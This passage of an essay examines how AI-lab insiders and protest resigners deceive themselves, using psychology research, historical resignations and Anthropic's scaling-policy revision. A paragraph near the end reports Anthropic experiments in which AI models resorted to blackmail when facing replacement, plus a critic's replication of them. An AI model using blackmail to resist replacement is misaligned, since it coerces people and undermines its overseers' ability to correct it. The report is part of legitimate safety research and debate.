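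Audience size does not show who had the most influence. According to Lichtenberg, Sharma's letter drew about a million views, Leike's thread 6.1 million and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. Yet Sharma claimed the greatest practical success, while Coxon claimed none. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference in audience, because the American public had turned against data centres during 2026.

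People who stay also struggle to make their case, because their successes are often confidential. When Hubinger led the team that looks for mistakes in Anthropic's approach to safety, he asked the public what the company should do differently. He promised to read every answer but said he would probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private. If one of those suggestions had led Anthropic to delay a model, the person who made it might never have found out. Joe Carlsmith showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. An outsider would need a list of the releases such people tried to delay or change, including the attempts that failed, to judge how much they restrain the company. That list would have to come largely from current employees, who could not publish it without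 the company's permission.

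## Are people who resign in protest more honest with themselves?

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who resign in protest deceive themselves less than people who stay. Those who resign usually look more honest, because they have given something up while their colleagues have kept their salaries. But they also have a decision to defend, and they may have to explain it for years to reporters, friends and employers. Psychologists have studied how people explain their successes and failures and how they remember their choices, and there is no reason to think the findings don't apply to people who resign.

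### Credit for successes, excuses for failures

Self-serving attribution means taking credit for good outcomes and blaming circumstances for bad ones. In *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) describe people as more likely to explain good events than bad ones by causes that lie in themselves, last a long time and affect much of their lives, such as talent.

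Sport is a good place to look for this bias because the results are real and the players care about them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases* (Allen, Robson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 69 studies of 10,515 athletes. Athletes tended to credit themselves for their successes and blame outside causes for their failures, with an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Roughly, a typical athlete explaining a win took more personal responsibility for the result than about 73 per cent of athletes explaining a loss. The effect was about the same when athletes explained their teams' results (0.63).

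An insider is more like a player judging how much of the team's result was due to her. Athletes claimed more personal responsibility for their team's successes than for its failures, but this effect was smaller (0.28) and is based on only four results. Publication bias may have inflated all these figures. Some of the athletes' bias may also be reasonable, since an athlete who usually wins has reason to suspect that something unusual caused a defeat.

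Resigning probably makes it easier to divide the credit this way. An employee has to say "we" about the bad decisions as well as the good ones, but after she leaves she can say that she fought for the delay and "they" released the product.

Elliot Richardson's case shows how much a story of principled resignation can leave out. Richardson was Nixon's attorney general in October 1973, when he and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, left office rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, Archibald Cox. In their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck praised both men for standing on principle. Reviewing the book, Robert Shapiro (1976) replied that Richardson had spent the previous week helping the White House press Cox to accept limits on his access to Nixon's tapes. Few people knew this. Richardson's reason for refusing to dismiss Cox was also fairly narrow.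 He had promised a Senate committee that he would not do so without cause.

Richardson may simply have thought that a compromise over the tapes was acceptable and a dismissal was not. But people who admire a resignation seldom ask what the official was doing the week before, and the official has little reason to bring it up.

### Doubts that move back in time

People also remember their choices as better than they were. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, people asked which of two options had a certain feature attributed more of the good features to the one they had chosen, sometimes correctly and sometimes by mistake. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review by Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), gives the example of someone who picks a house with a hole in its roof over one with a wonderful view, and later remembers the chosen house as having the view. The review found solid evidence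 for this kind of mix-up when researchers show people a list of features and ask which option each belongs to. The evidence that people distort facts, invent features or selectively forget them is weaker. No experiment in the review waited longer than two days to test memory, so the results are only a rough guide to how people remember a career.

The effect generally appeared when people had chosen an option, but not when an experimenter had assigned it. This could make leavers more prone to it than stayers, because resigning requires a choice, while people may stay for years without deciding to. People also remembered the option they *believed* they had chosen more favourably, even when they were wrong about which it was. Robert McNamara wrote that he didn't know whether he had quit or been fired. A person with such a doubt who comes to believe they quit may start to remember good reasons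 for quitting.

A former insider may also come to believe that she had doubts earlier than she did. YouGov (2015) found that 38 per cent of Americans remembered being in favour of sending troops to Iraq in 2003, whereas 63 per cent had expressed support in a Gallup poll just before the invasion. More than half of Democrats had been in favour at the time, but only 19 per cent said in 2015 that they had been. The two polls questioned different people, some of whom had been children in 2003, but leaving out everyone under 30 raised the overall 2015 figure only to 41 per cent. Some respondents may also have remembered their support but been embarrassed to admit it.

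Most of these people had never had to decide whether to resign over the war. An official who resigned has more reason to remember early doubts, because they make her look perceptive and her departure look less sudden. In 2009, Richard Haass published his estimate that he had been 60 to 40 against the war. By then, opposing it was much more respectable than it had been in 2002. He may well have remembered correctly, but a note written in 2002 would be better evidence.

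She can come to remember her motives as purer in the same way. James Thomson gave three reasons for leaving the White House, one of them a job offer from Harvard, and said he couldn't rank them. Few interviewers would want to hear about the job offer. After twenty conversations about her principles, someone who left for equally mixed reasons may sincerely believe that principle was her only reason.

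### What former members say about the places they left

Ordinary employees tend to be too kind to an employer they are leaving. König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, review research comparing the reasons people gave for leaving in exit interviews with those they gave in later questionnaires. The two matched only weakly, and people had often held back criticism, perhaps because they expected to deal with the company again. In their own survey of 164 German employees, those who had had an exit interview said they complained less about their former employer. This could be because the interview left a good impression, or because companies more often interview people who are leaving on good terms.

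People who denounce the place they left are therefore unusual, and sociologists of religion have argued about them for decades. In the late 1970s David Bromley and Anson Shupe began calling the stories that people told after leaving new religious movements "atrocity tales". They were interested in how opponents used the stories and thought it didn't matter whether the stories were true. Bryan Wilson went further in *Apostates and New Religious Movements* in 1994, arguing that neither a researcher nor a court could readily rely on a former member who had turned against a group. He wrote that such a person "is generally in need of self-justification", and so blames former friends for his own past and presents himself first as a victim and then as a "redeemed crusader".

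Wilson's description of the motives is believable and matches what research on self-serving attribution would predict. But a person with a motive to exaggerate may have little need to do so. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) notes that Scientology published Wilson's essay, and compares his claim with two sets of court cases. In a custody case that ended in 1995, an English judge, Alan Ward, heard from current and former members of the Children of God. He thought one former member was campaigning against the group to ease her conscience and was painting the picture as black as she could. He added that "even stripping away layers of blackness, the picture still remains black". He also found that one witness for the group saw everything through rose-coloured spectacles.

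Kent has a stake in this debate because other scholars had criticised him for relying on former members. Two disputes are enough to refute the claim that former members are never reliable, but too few to show how often they are reliable. Benjamin Zablocki made a broader comparison, of 105 former members of religious communities with 176 believers. He found the former members' answers no less consistent than the believers', though consistent answers can still be wrong.

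How people leave seems to affect what they say. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial groups. Two thirds said they were "wiser for the experience", and only 7 per cent chose "angry". He found them through posters and advertisements, so they may not be typical, but they were milder than the public image of a former cult member. Some of the harshest statements came from people whose families had hired someone to talk them out of their beliefs, often by force. In 1975 a 19-year-old Canadian, Linda Epstein, signed a statement after three nights of this, saying she would have killed her parents if the leaders of the Hare Krishna movement had ordered it. Nine months later she rejoined the movement and then said she had signed under duress.

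Departing AI researchers aren't locked in hotel rooms, but a new employer, a campaign group or a newspaper can also reward them for telling one version of the story over another. When a witness was very emotional, Judge Ward looked for corroboration, and he found much of it in the group's own publications. The leaked contracts that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign are similar evidence about OpenAI, and they would be just as damaging if he had held a grudge against the company.

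### Must emigrants love the new country?

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman (1970) described how leaving can change a person's view of both the place they left and the place they moved to. Emigrants break strong ties and then go through the difficulty of adjusting to a new society. Hirschman thought these hardships produced a "strong psychological compulsion to like" the new country. In retrospect, the old country looks worse than ever to emigrants, and they put off admitting any doubts about the new one. Hirschman illustrated this with a joke about two German immigrants who meet in New York after many years. One asks whether the other is happy, and he answers in English that he is and in German that he isn't.

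His idea is close to cognitive dissonance, so the failed replications in that field are a reason for caution. It also fits some people who resign better than others. Jan Leike, who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, had a new employer to like. Someone who resigns with no job to go to doesn't, and she may come to need to believe that she was right to resign.

Hirschman also thought that most emigrants soon stopped caring what happened in the place they had left. People who resign in protest keep arguing with their former organization, which he considered closer to complaining from inside than to ordinary leaving. This may keep them more accurate, because former colleagues will quickly correct a researcher who exaggerates about her old company, a check that an emigrant criticizing his old village may not face.

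Jacob Coxon's account doesn't fit Hirschman's description, since he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. But he said this just after leaving. If Hirschman was right, accounts like his should become more critical over the years, which can be checked by comparing people's first interviews with their later memoirs.

### What does a public resignation change?

George Ball thought his resignation would be forgotten in a day, but those who do resign may expect too much of the act. Weisband and Franck argued that every protest resignation benefits the political system, whether or not the policy changes, because it stimulates public debate. Shapiro doubted this, since officials who want vindication may give a slanted account, and a president can't always answer them without revealing secrets. Weisband and Franck's claim is also suspiciously hard to disprove.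 Someone who resigns can take credit if the policy changes and say she raised awareness if it doesn't, much as an insider who stays can count every defeat as proof that she is needed.

Richardson and Ruckelshaus are the best case for resigning. Their departure helped force Nixon to hand over the tapes and appoint a new special prosecutor, and it prompted the first steps toward the impeachment inquiry. But Robert Bork, the next in line, stayed and dismissed Cox. He said he feared that the Justice Department would be crippled if everyone left. In Shapiro's view, Bork then kept the prosecutor's staff at work and chose a capable successor, so the investigation also needed someone to stay. The resignations may also have had an effect thirty years later, when George W. Bush recalled them before changing his surveillance programme. Richardson had died in 1999 and could not have known this, so people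 who leave can also underestimate their influence.

Anthony Eden's resignation as British foreign secretary in February 1938 achieved much less. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, went on appeasing the dictators and signed the Munich agreement that September. Eden had not mentioned the incident that led him to resign, Chamberlain's rebuff of a secret diplomatic approach from President Roosevelt. Robin Cook's resignation in 2003 did not keep Britain out of Iraq either. Kokotajlo's departure helped change OpenAI's contracts, but they were a specific abuse that the company could easily end, and he had wanted it to stop racing and focus on safety.

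Leaving can also weaken the people who remain. Hirschman warned that complaints from inside lose their force when an organisation's most valuable members go. Rosie Campbell gave Miles Brundage's departure as one of her reasons for leaving OpenAI, so one resignation may deprive a company's critics of more than one colleague. Dobel (1999), in *The ethics of resigning*, counts leverage among the benefits of being able to resign, and an official who resigns loses that leverage.

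The product reviewer whose staying lowered the risk of serious harm from 45 to 42 per cent could easily overestimate the effect of a public warning. Suppose she expects the warning to lower the risk under her successor to 35 per cent, so that leaving looks 7 points better than staying. If the warning lowers it only to 44 per cent, leaving is 2 points worse. She could make this mistake for much the same reason that insiders overrate their influence. She learns within a day how many people have read her warning, but she may never learn whether anyone at the company delayed a release because of it.

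### When a sacrifice makes a belief more credible

People who leave usually give up money and status, so their beliefs seem less likely to be ones they hold for convenience. According to Weisband and Franck's figures, which Shapiro reports, American officials who resigned in protest during the twentieth century did suffer for it. Only 8.7 per cent of those who resigned did so in protest, while in Britain 53.8 per cent went public and lost much less by it.

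| | Resigned in protest | Resigned quietly |
|---|---|---|
| American officials who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| American officials who returned to government at all | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| British officials who regained an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Shapiro warned against reading too much into these numbers. A protester might have stayed out of government because another party took power, or because he no longer wanted a post. Weisband and Franck also counted anyone who criticised the government clearly and publicly within two years of leaving. Thomson might qualify by that standard, although he never described his departure as a protest. Still, the gap between the countries fits Thomson's comparison of Washington with parliamentary systems. An American who gives up a career this way offers stronger evidence of sincerity than a British minister who can expect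 to return to office.

A sacrifice is evidence only of the belief that motivated it. Coxon's forgone shares suggest that he meant what he said about the race to superintelligence, but not that his leaving would slow it. Before a person resigns, the money she would lose gives her a motive to doubt that the institution is so bad. If Hirschman was right, having given up the money gives her a motive to be sure that it is. What she wrote before resigning is therefore more credible than what she says afterwards.

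The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. An engineer who moves to a rival may lose some shares but gain others, and her new employer may be glad to hear that her old company was reckless. Some people may also value public attention more than their post. Weisband and Franck thought that Harold Ickes, who left President Truman's cabinet in 1946, could not have acted out of self-interest because he was too old to run for president. Truman said that Ickes had wanted to be president "in the worst way". Truman had his own reasons for saying so, but Ickes's age is weak evidence that he no longer wanted the office.

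Relief from guilt is harder for outsiders to see. A person who can't bear her part in a harmful project can end that part by leaving, even if the harm continues unchanged. That is a respectable reason to go, but it also gives her a motive to believe that nobody could have done any good by staying. If she later hears that her successor has won the safeguard she fought for, she ought to be delighted. If she is annoyed instead, she may have come to need the place to be as bad as she said.

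## Which checks have insiders used against self-deception, and do they work?

Joe Carlsmith described his precautions more fully than most insiders have when he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. He had negotiated the right to publish, named something that would make him leave, and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. He also accepted shares in the company, which some of his readers thought was a mistake. Nobody seems to have tested whether precautions like these help insiders judge themselves more accurately, so the evidence comes from people and companies that tried them and from laboratory experiments on smaller decisions.

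### Freedom to publish and contact with critics

Under Carlsmith's agreement, Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his own work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He can write about anything else, including AI, without approval, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally keeps the company's communications staff updated on what he plans to write about AI.

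The agreement protects Carlsmith from a loss of independence that he might not notice, since someone who needs permission for every essay may stop thinking about subjects that would cause trouble. But he expected other pressures to remain, because he would know confidential things, he would be busy, and readers might judge his views differently because of where he worked. He could therefore gradually stop publishing without any manager forbidding it, and he would have an innocent explanation for each essay he didn't write. Keeping count would help. If he published ten pieces on the dangers of AI in the year before he joined and two in the year after, he should ask whether he had met his own condition for leaving, however busy he had been.

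Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon suggests that senior staff at Anthropic can speak quite freely about the danger of AI. The Next Web stressed that Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk on the record and in his own name, while leading the work meant to reduce it. A harder test of the company's openness would be an employee writing that Anthropic had released a particular model over their objections.

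Carlsmith also worried that working at Anthropic would change his views, because people absorb a lot from those around them. He planned to keep talking to people with different opinions about AI. But he would not promise never to move towards his colleagues' views, since he had no strong reason to mistrust his future conclusions. That is fair, because his colleagues may know things he doesn't. His essay at least records that he started out substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic. If he and his colleagues agree in a few years, he can ask who changed their mind, and on what evidence.

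Talking to critics does little good if an insider listens only for weak points in what they say. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. People tend to find fault with studies whose results they dislike, and asking participants to be fair and unbiased made no difference. The bias went away when the researchers told them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

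An insider can ask this about her own evidence. If she takes her manager's long silence after a memo as a sign that he is thinking it over, would she have taken a quick reply as a sign that he wasn't? But a researcher gave the people in the experiment the instruction, while she would have to remember it herself, when she might least want to.

### The dispute over shares

One reader told Carlsmith that refusing shares was among the most basic precautions he could take. The reader argued that someone who helps decide what Claude should be like might conclude that training it further was unsafe, and shouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he did not want to turn down so much money casually. He could give some of it away, and he valued the security, the freedom to fund his own projects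 and being able to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

Carlsmith was admirably frank about his selfish reasons. The plan's weakness is that it leaves the decision to his future self, who may have more money at stake and will have spent longer among colleagues who kept their shares. He would also have a conflict of interest before he owned any shares, because he would receive them only if he stayed long enough. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, which avoided some of these problems.

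Refusing shares has drawbacks besides the lost money. Carlsmith pointed out that if only safety staff felt obliged to refuse shares, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more powerful, and fewer good researchers would want to work on safety. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same total in cash. Another commenter thought that an employee with shares might be more persuasive inside the company, because he could tell colleagues that an expensive safety measure would hurt him too. The commenter thought that having no shares was better for persuading outsiders.

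Some employees promise their shares to charity. One wrote that he had made a legally binding pledge to give away half of his, the most that Anthropic would match. He said the company adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early staff give. Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million and pledges half, and the company matches the gift in shares. The charities would receive $4 million, and she would keep $1 million. If the share price halved, she would lose $500,000 and the charities would lose $2 million. The pledge has halved her own stake, but if she cares about those charities, she may now be more eager for the price to rise.

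So a pledge is a good answer to the suspicion that she stays for the money, but it does little to stop her caring how the company does. Refusing the shares, or selling them as soon as she can, addresses both problems, though her salary and her friends at work would still influence her.

### Being able to afford to leave

Carlsmith planned to have enough money to leave even if Anthropic's shares or the wider AI industry lost value. Such savings could reduce self-deception indirectly. On Alfred Mele's account, bias depends on what a person would lose by being wrong, and an insider with savings loses less by admitting that she has no influence.

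The evidence that savings work as a check is indirect. David Gray Widder and his colleagues found that insecure jobs often kept software workers from acting on their concerns, and the Justice Department officials who threatened to resign in January 2021 had only 17 days of work to lose. Savings also make it harder for an insider to give the wrong reason for staying. If she says she can't afford to leave but could live for three years without a salary, she must have another reason.

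The usual way to lose this protection is to spend more. Suppose an insider has saved $240,000 and spends $6,000 a month. She could live for 40 months without a job. Four years later she has saved $360,000, but she has bought a bigger house and spends $15,000 a month, so her savings would last only 24 months. She should therefore track how many months her savings would last rather than how large they are.

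### Keeping a record of attempts

A historian could date the decline of Robert McNamara's influence fairly precisely from John McNaughton's diary, but not from McNamara's memoir. An insider could keep a similar record of what she asked for and what happened. It would protect her from remembering mainly her victories, and from deciding afterwards that she had expected a result all along. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated the second problem in the 1970s. They asked students to predict what would come of Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow, and later to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they actually had.

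An insider who lists her requests and their results should also write down, before learning each result, how likely the outcome she wants would be if her probable successor held the post. Many of the requests would have succeeded without her, so the list alone would not show how much influence she has.

| What she asked for | Chance of it happening with her successor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer warning to users | 80% | Granted |
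| An extra week of testing | 60% | Granted |
| A second look at a known fault | 50% | Granted |
| A three-month delay | 30% | Refused |
| Review by an outside laboratory | 20% | Refused |

She got three of the five things she asked for, and she might well say that she wins most of her arguments. But by her own estimates, her successor would have got

0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.4

of them. Her estimated effect is 0.6 of a request, and it came from the smaller ones. A difference that size could easily be luck. If she kept the same record for fifty similar requests and got 30 when she had expected 24, luck would be a less likely explanation.

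The middle column is the weak point, because she could make herself look influential by underrating her successor. A colleague with no reason to flatter her could fill it in. The record should also include objections she decided to save for later, with the date she expected to raise each one. An insider in James Thomson's effectiveness trap would then have a growing list of missed dates. She may have to leave out names and technical details, because taking a full account home could breach confidentiality.

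### Planning to think again

An insider can also decide in advance when she will reconsider. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) tested a simple plan of this kind. They adapted Barry Staw's experiment on funding a company's two divisions. Half of the 83 participants wrote three times that if the situation looked unfavourable, they would deliberate thoroughly. Among participants who got bad news, those with the plan put less new money into the division they had chosen than those without it.

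But people with the plan seemed to invest less whatever news they received, so the plan may have made them more cautious in general without making them respond better to failure. Doerflinger and colleagues then ran two experiments with a card game based on poker, in which players could work out their chance of losing and won or lost real money. People who had planned to deliberate matched their decisions to the odds more closely than people who had planned to decide quickly. In the second of these, a group with neither plan fell in between, so part of the difference may have come from the plan to be quick. The deliberators averaged 3.37 seconds per decision, compared with 3.15 seconds for the group with no plan.

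An effect of a fifth of a second in a card game is weak evidence about career decisions. A 2007 finding that Doerflinger and colleagues describe may be more useful. Marlone Henderson and two co-authors had people choose a strategy for a knowledge test and then take it. Some planned to switch strategies if they got disappointing feedback, and did so even when their recent answers had been improving. Others planned to respond to such feedback by thinking about how the strategy was going, and switched only if their recent answers had also been getting worse.

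An insider faces the same choice when she writes a red line. "If they release it over my objection, I will leave" is harder to evade, but it might make her leave over one bad week at a place that was improving. "I will think about leaving" lets her take account of what she has learned, but it also gives her another chance to talk herself into staying, and she has more to lose than the card players, who had only a little money at stake when they reconsidered.

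In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw reported that people invested less in a losing product if they had set a minimum target beforehand, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. The second finding is in doubt. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempted replication. It focused on accountability for how a decision is made and failed, even though the researchers followed the original procedure closely and then tried a stronger version.

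### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented recent test of a written red line comes from a company, Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability that a model might reach and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version without that commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but turned several stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

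Anthropic (2026) wrote that the levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk. But it could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. By the time such trials ended, it had more powerful models. Governments had also done less than it had hoped, and some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to provide alone.

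Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that declaring a model to be over one of the later lines could have badly damaged Anthropic, with little public benefit, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models were still below the line. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wished it were not in that position. A red line with a heavy penalty gives the people who apply it a strong motive not to see when it has been crossed.

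Critics replied that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it then withdrew. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of the company, who said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying that, unlike vaguer promises, this was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, conceded much of this. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this reflected poor judgement.

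The original wording was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest change to a promise it would not keep. Habryka also thought the company was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that it should still answer for breaking its word.

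An executive defended the change with a version of the replacement argument, saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so the problem was foreseeable. If the commitment depended on what competitors did, the company could have said so more prominently from the start.

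Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would be much less resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. This work required many departments to cooperate, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to put it off. The commitment therefore seems to have worked well where the company could meet it without too much sacrifice, but the company removed it before it could force a pause.

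Some of Anthropic's reasons don't apply to an individual. An insider can resign without waiting for rivals to do the same or for anyone to invent new technology. But she would face the same ambiguity about whether someone had crossed her line, and the same pressure to decide that nobody had. She can also rewrite her promise whenever she likes. Anthropic published three more versions of its policy between April and the end of May 2026. Frequent revisions can be a sign of learning, but anyone relying on the policy has to keep checking which commitments remain.

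Chris Painter of METR worried that without sharp thresholds, danger might rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Insiders' personal limits can slip gradually too. According to Zvi, Karnofsky has apparently written down when he would favour a unilateral pause, but the document is private. If he shared it with someone outside the company, that person could later tell him whether his position had shifted. Zvi expects Anthropic to go ahead in nearly all circumstances, and he has publicly promised to say he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at a significant cost.

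### An exit condition with a date, an event and a judge

Carlsmith's stated grounds for leaving are partly exit conditions. He would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave, and he hoped that if he concluded joining had been a mistake, he would simply admit it and go. He thought it more likely that he would leave because he could do better work elsewhere. He did not say how far his writing would have to decline before he left, when he would check, or who else would decide, so even an honest person with these conditions could stay too long without noticing.

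A safety researcher at an AI company who wanted to close them might write this in January 2027:

> On 31 January 2028, Maria will check whether the company released any new model during 2027 without first giving an outside evaluator at least 14 days to test it. She will go by the dates the company and the evaluator have published. If it did, or if she can't tell, I will hand in my notice by the end of February. I can change this only with her agreement, and not after 30 June 2027.

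The event that would make the researcher leave is something the company does, which is much easier to check than how dangerous a model is. If it is unclear whether the event has happened, that counts against staying, so she gains nothing from the confusion. She can correct a badly written condition during the first six months, but not in the week when it would make her leave.

The condition could still fail. The company might give the evaluator 14 days with a weaker version of the model, or decide that an update doesn't count as a new model, much as OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need a safety report. It might also skip the test to fix a dangerous fault quickly, and the researcher would then have to leave over a decision she supported. Maria can handle some of these cases if the researcher explains the condition's purpose as well as its wording.

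The event should also be one that might really happen. Suppose that the researcher thinks it equally likely that her company is careful or careless. A careless company would break the condition in a given year with a probability of 60 per cent, and a careful one with a probability of 10 per cent. If the company breaks it, the chance that it is careless rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

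If the year passes without a breach, the chance that her company is careless falls to about 31 per cent, so she has learned something either way. Suppose instead she had promised to leave only if the company publicly abandoned all safety work. Perhaps a careless company would do that in 2 per cent of years and a careful one never would. After a year in which it didn't happen, the chance would still be 49.5 per cent, so she would have learned almost nothing.

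### Who should be able to say "leave"?

Maria has a narrow job in the example. An insider could also ask someone to review everything once a year and say whether she should leave, so that the decision isn't made by the person with the most to justify. In one experiment that Doerflinger and colleagues describe, groups played city councillors who were paying for a troubled kindergarten project. They were less inclined to keep adding money if they had planned to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions, which is the position a real outsider would be in.

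In research described by Northwestern University's Kellogg business school (2009), Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky found that someone who takes over a failing decision could keep committing more to it on behalf of the original decision maker if the two had a connection. Organisations often choose someone who knows the problem and the people involved, but the researchers recommended a completely unrelated outsider. That would rule out most of the people an insider would naturally ask, such as a former colleague, her husband or the friend who encouraged her to take the job.

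A stranger has a different weakness as an adviser, because he knows only what the insider tells him. If she describes her successes in detail and her failures briefly, he will probably advise her to stay, and she can tell people that an independent adviser agreed with her. His advice would be better if he read her record of attempts and spoke to a colleague who thinks she should leave. Much of what he needs may be confidential, so some insiders could ask only another employee with the same access, who has the same reasons to think well of the company.

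No adviser can make her resign, whatever authority she has given him. She could tell several friends in advance that she will follow his advice, which would make ignoring him embarrassing. But in experiments by Dorison and colleagues, people persisted about as often in private as in public, which suggests that an audience alone won't change much. Her friends would need to know what she had promised and be willing to ask about it.

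### A resignation letter in the drawer

In June 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior officer in the American armed forces, wrote several drafts of a resignation letter. He regretted walking with President Trump across a square near the White House just after police had driven protesters from it. Peter Baker and Susan Glasser tell the story in *The Divider* (2022). Milley consulted people he trusted, including the former defence secretary Robert Gates, who warned him that a resignation would be news for only a day. He never sent the letter and decided to resist from inside. His goals included preventing an unnecessary war and keeping Trump from using soldiers to stay in power.

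Drafting a resignation letter forces an insider to state her objections in words she would be willing to sign, and it makes leaving slightly easier on the day. She can also compare the letter with her later views. If she rereads it after two years and every complaint is still true, she needs a better reason for staying than the one she had when she wrote it. Milley's goals were more definite than most, since he could have seen whether a war began or soldiers went into the streets. It would have been much harder for him to know whether his presence had prevented either.

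But a resignation letter kept in a drawer may mainly comfort its writer. She can feel that she is the kind of person who would resign, then go back to work. Thomson got the same feeling from imagining that he burned his White House pass. Daniel Levin went further in 2004 by handing his signed letter to James Comey. Once someone else holds the letter, its writer no longer has full control over whether she stays.

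### Asking outsiders what is wrong

One check is to invite criticism, as Hubinger did when he publicly asked what Anthropic should do differently. He especially wanted suggestions he had not heard before. He said people were welcome to reply that Anthropic should shut down, but that he had obviously heard this already and would not find it very useful. This is an efficient way to collect new ideas, but it is less suited to finding out whether the whole enterprise is a mistake, because the most important objection may be one he has already heard.

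Some replies went beyond small improvements. One person asked Anthropic to plan how it would survive financially if it had to stop making its models more powerful. Another doubted that a team inside the company would ever seriously challenge the beliefs behind its strategy, and listed evidence that might call those beliefs into question. Hubinger had warned that he would probably not answer, so the people who replied could not easily tell whether they had changed anything.

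Criticism of the research by Hubinger's team worked better, because outsiders could check it. After Anthropic published experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail in an invented office, one critic ran his own versions of the scenario and posted the results. In one, the model stopped treating a planned change as a threat to its existence once he removed some instructions from the prompt. Hubinger had to defend the experiment's design in detail, and other readers could try it themselves.

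Nobody can observe what would have happened if someone else had held an insider's job. But she can tell critics what she expects to have changed at the company in two years if she is right about her influence, and ask what they expect to see if she is wrong. If the predictions are the same, she needs to find a better test before the two years begin.
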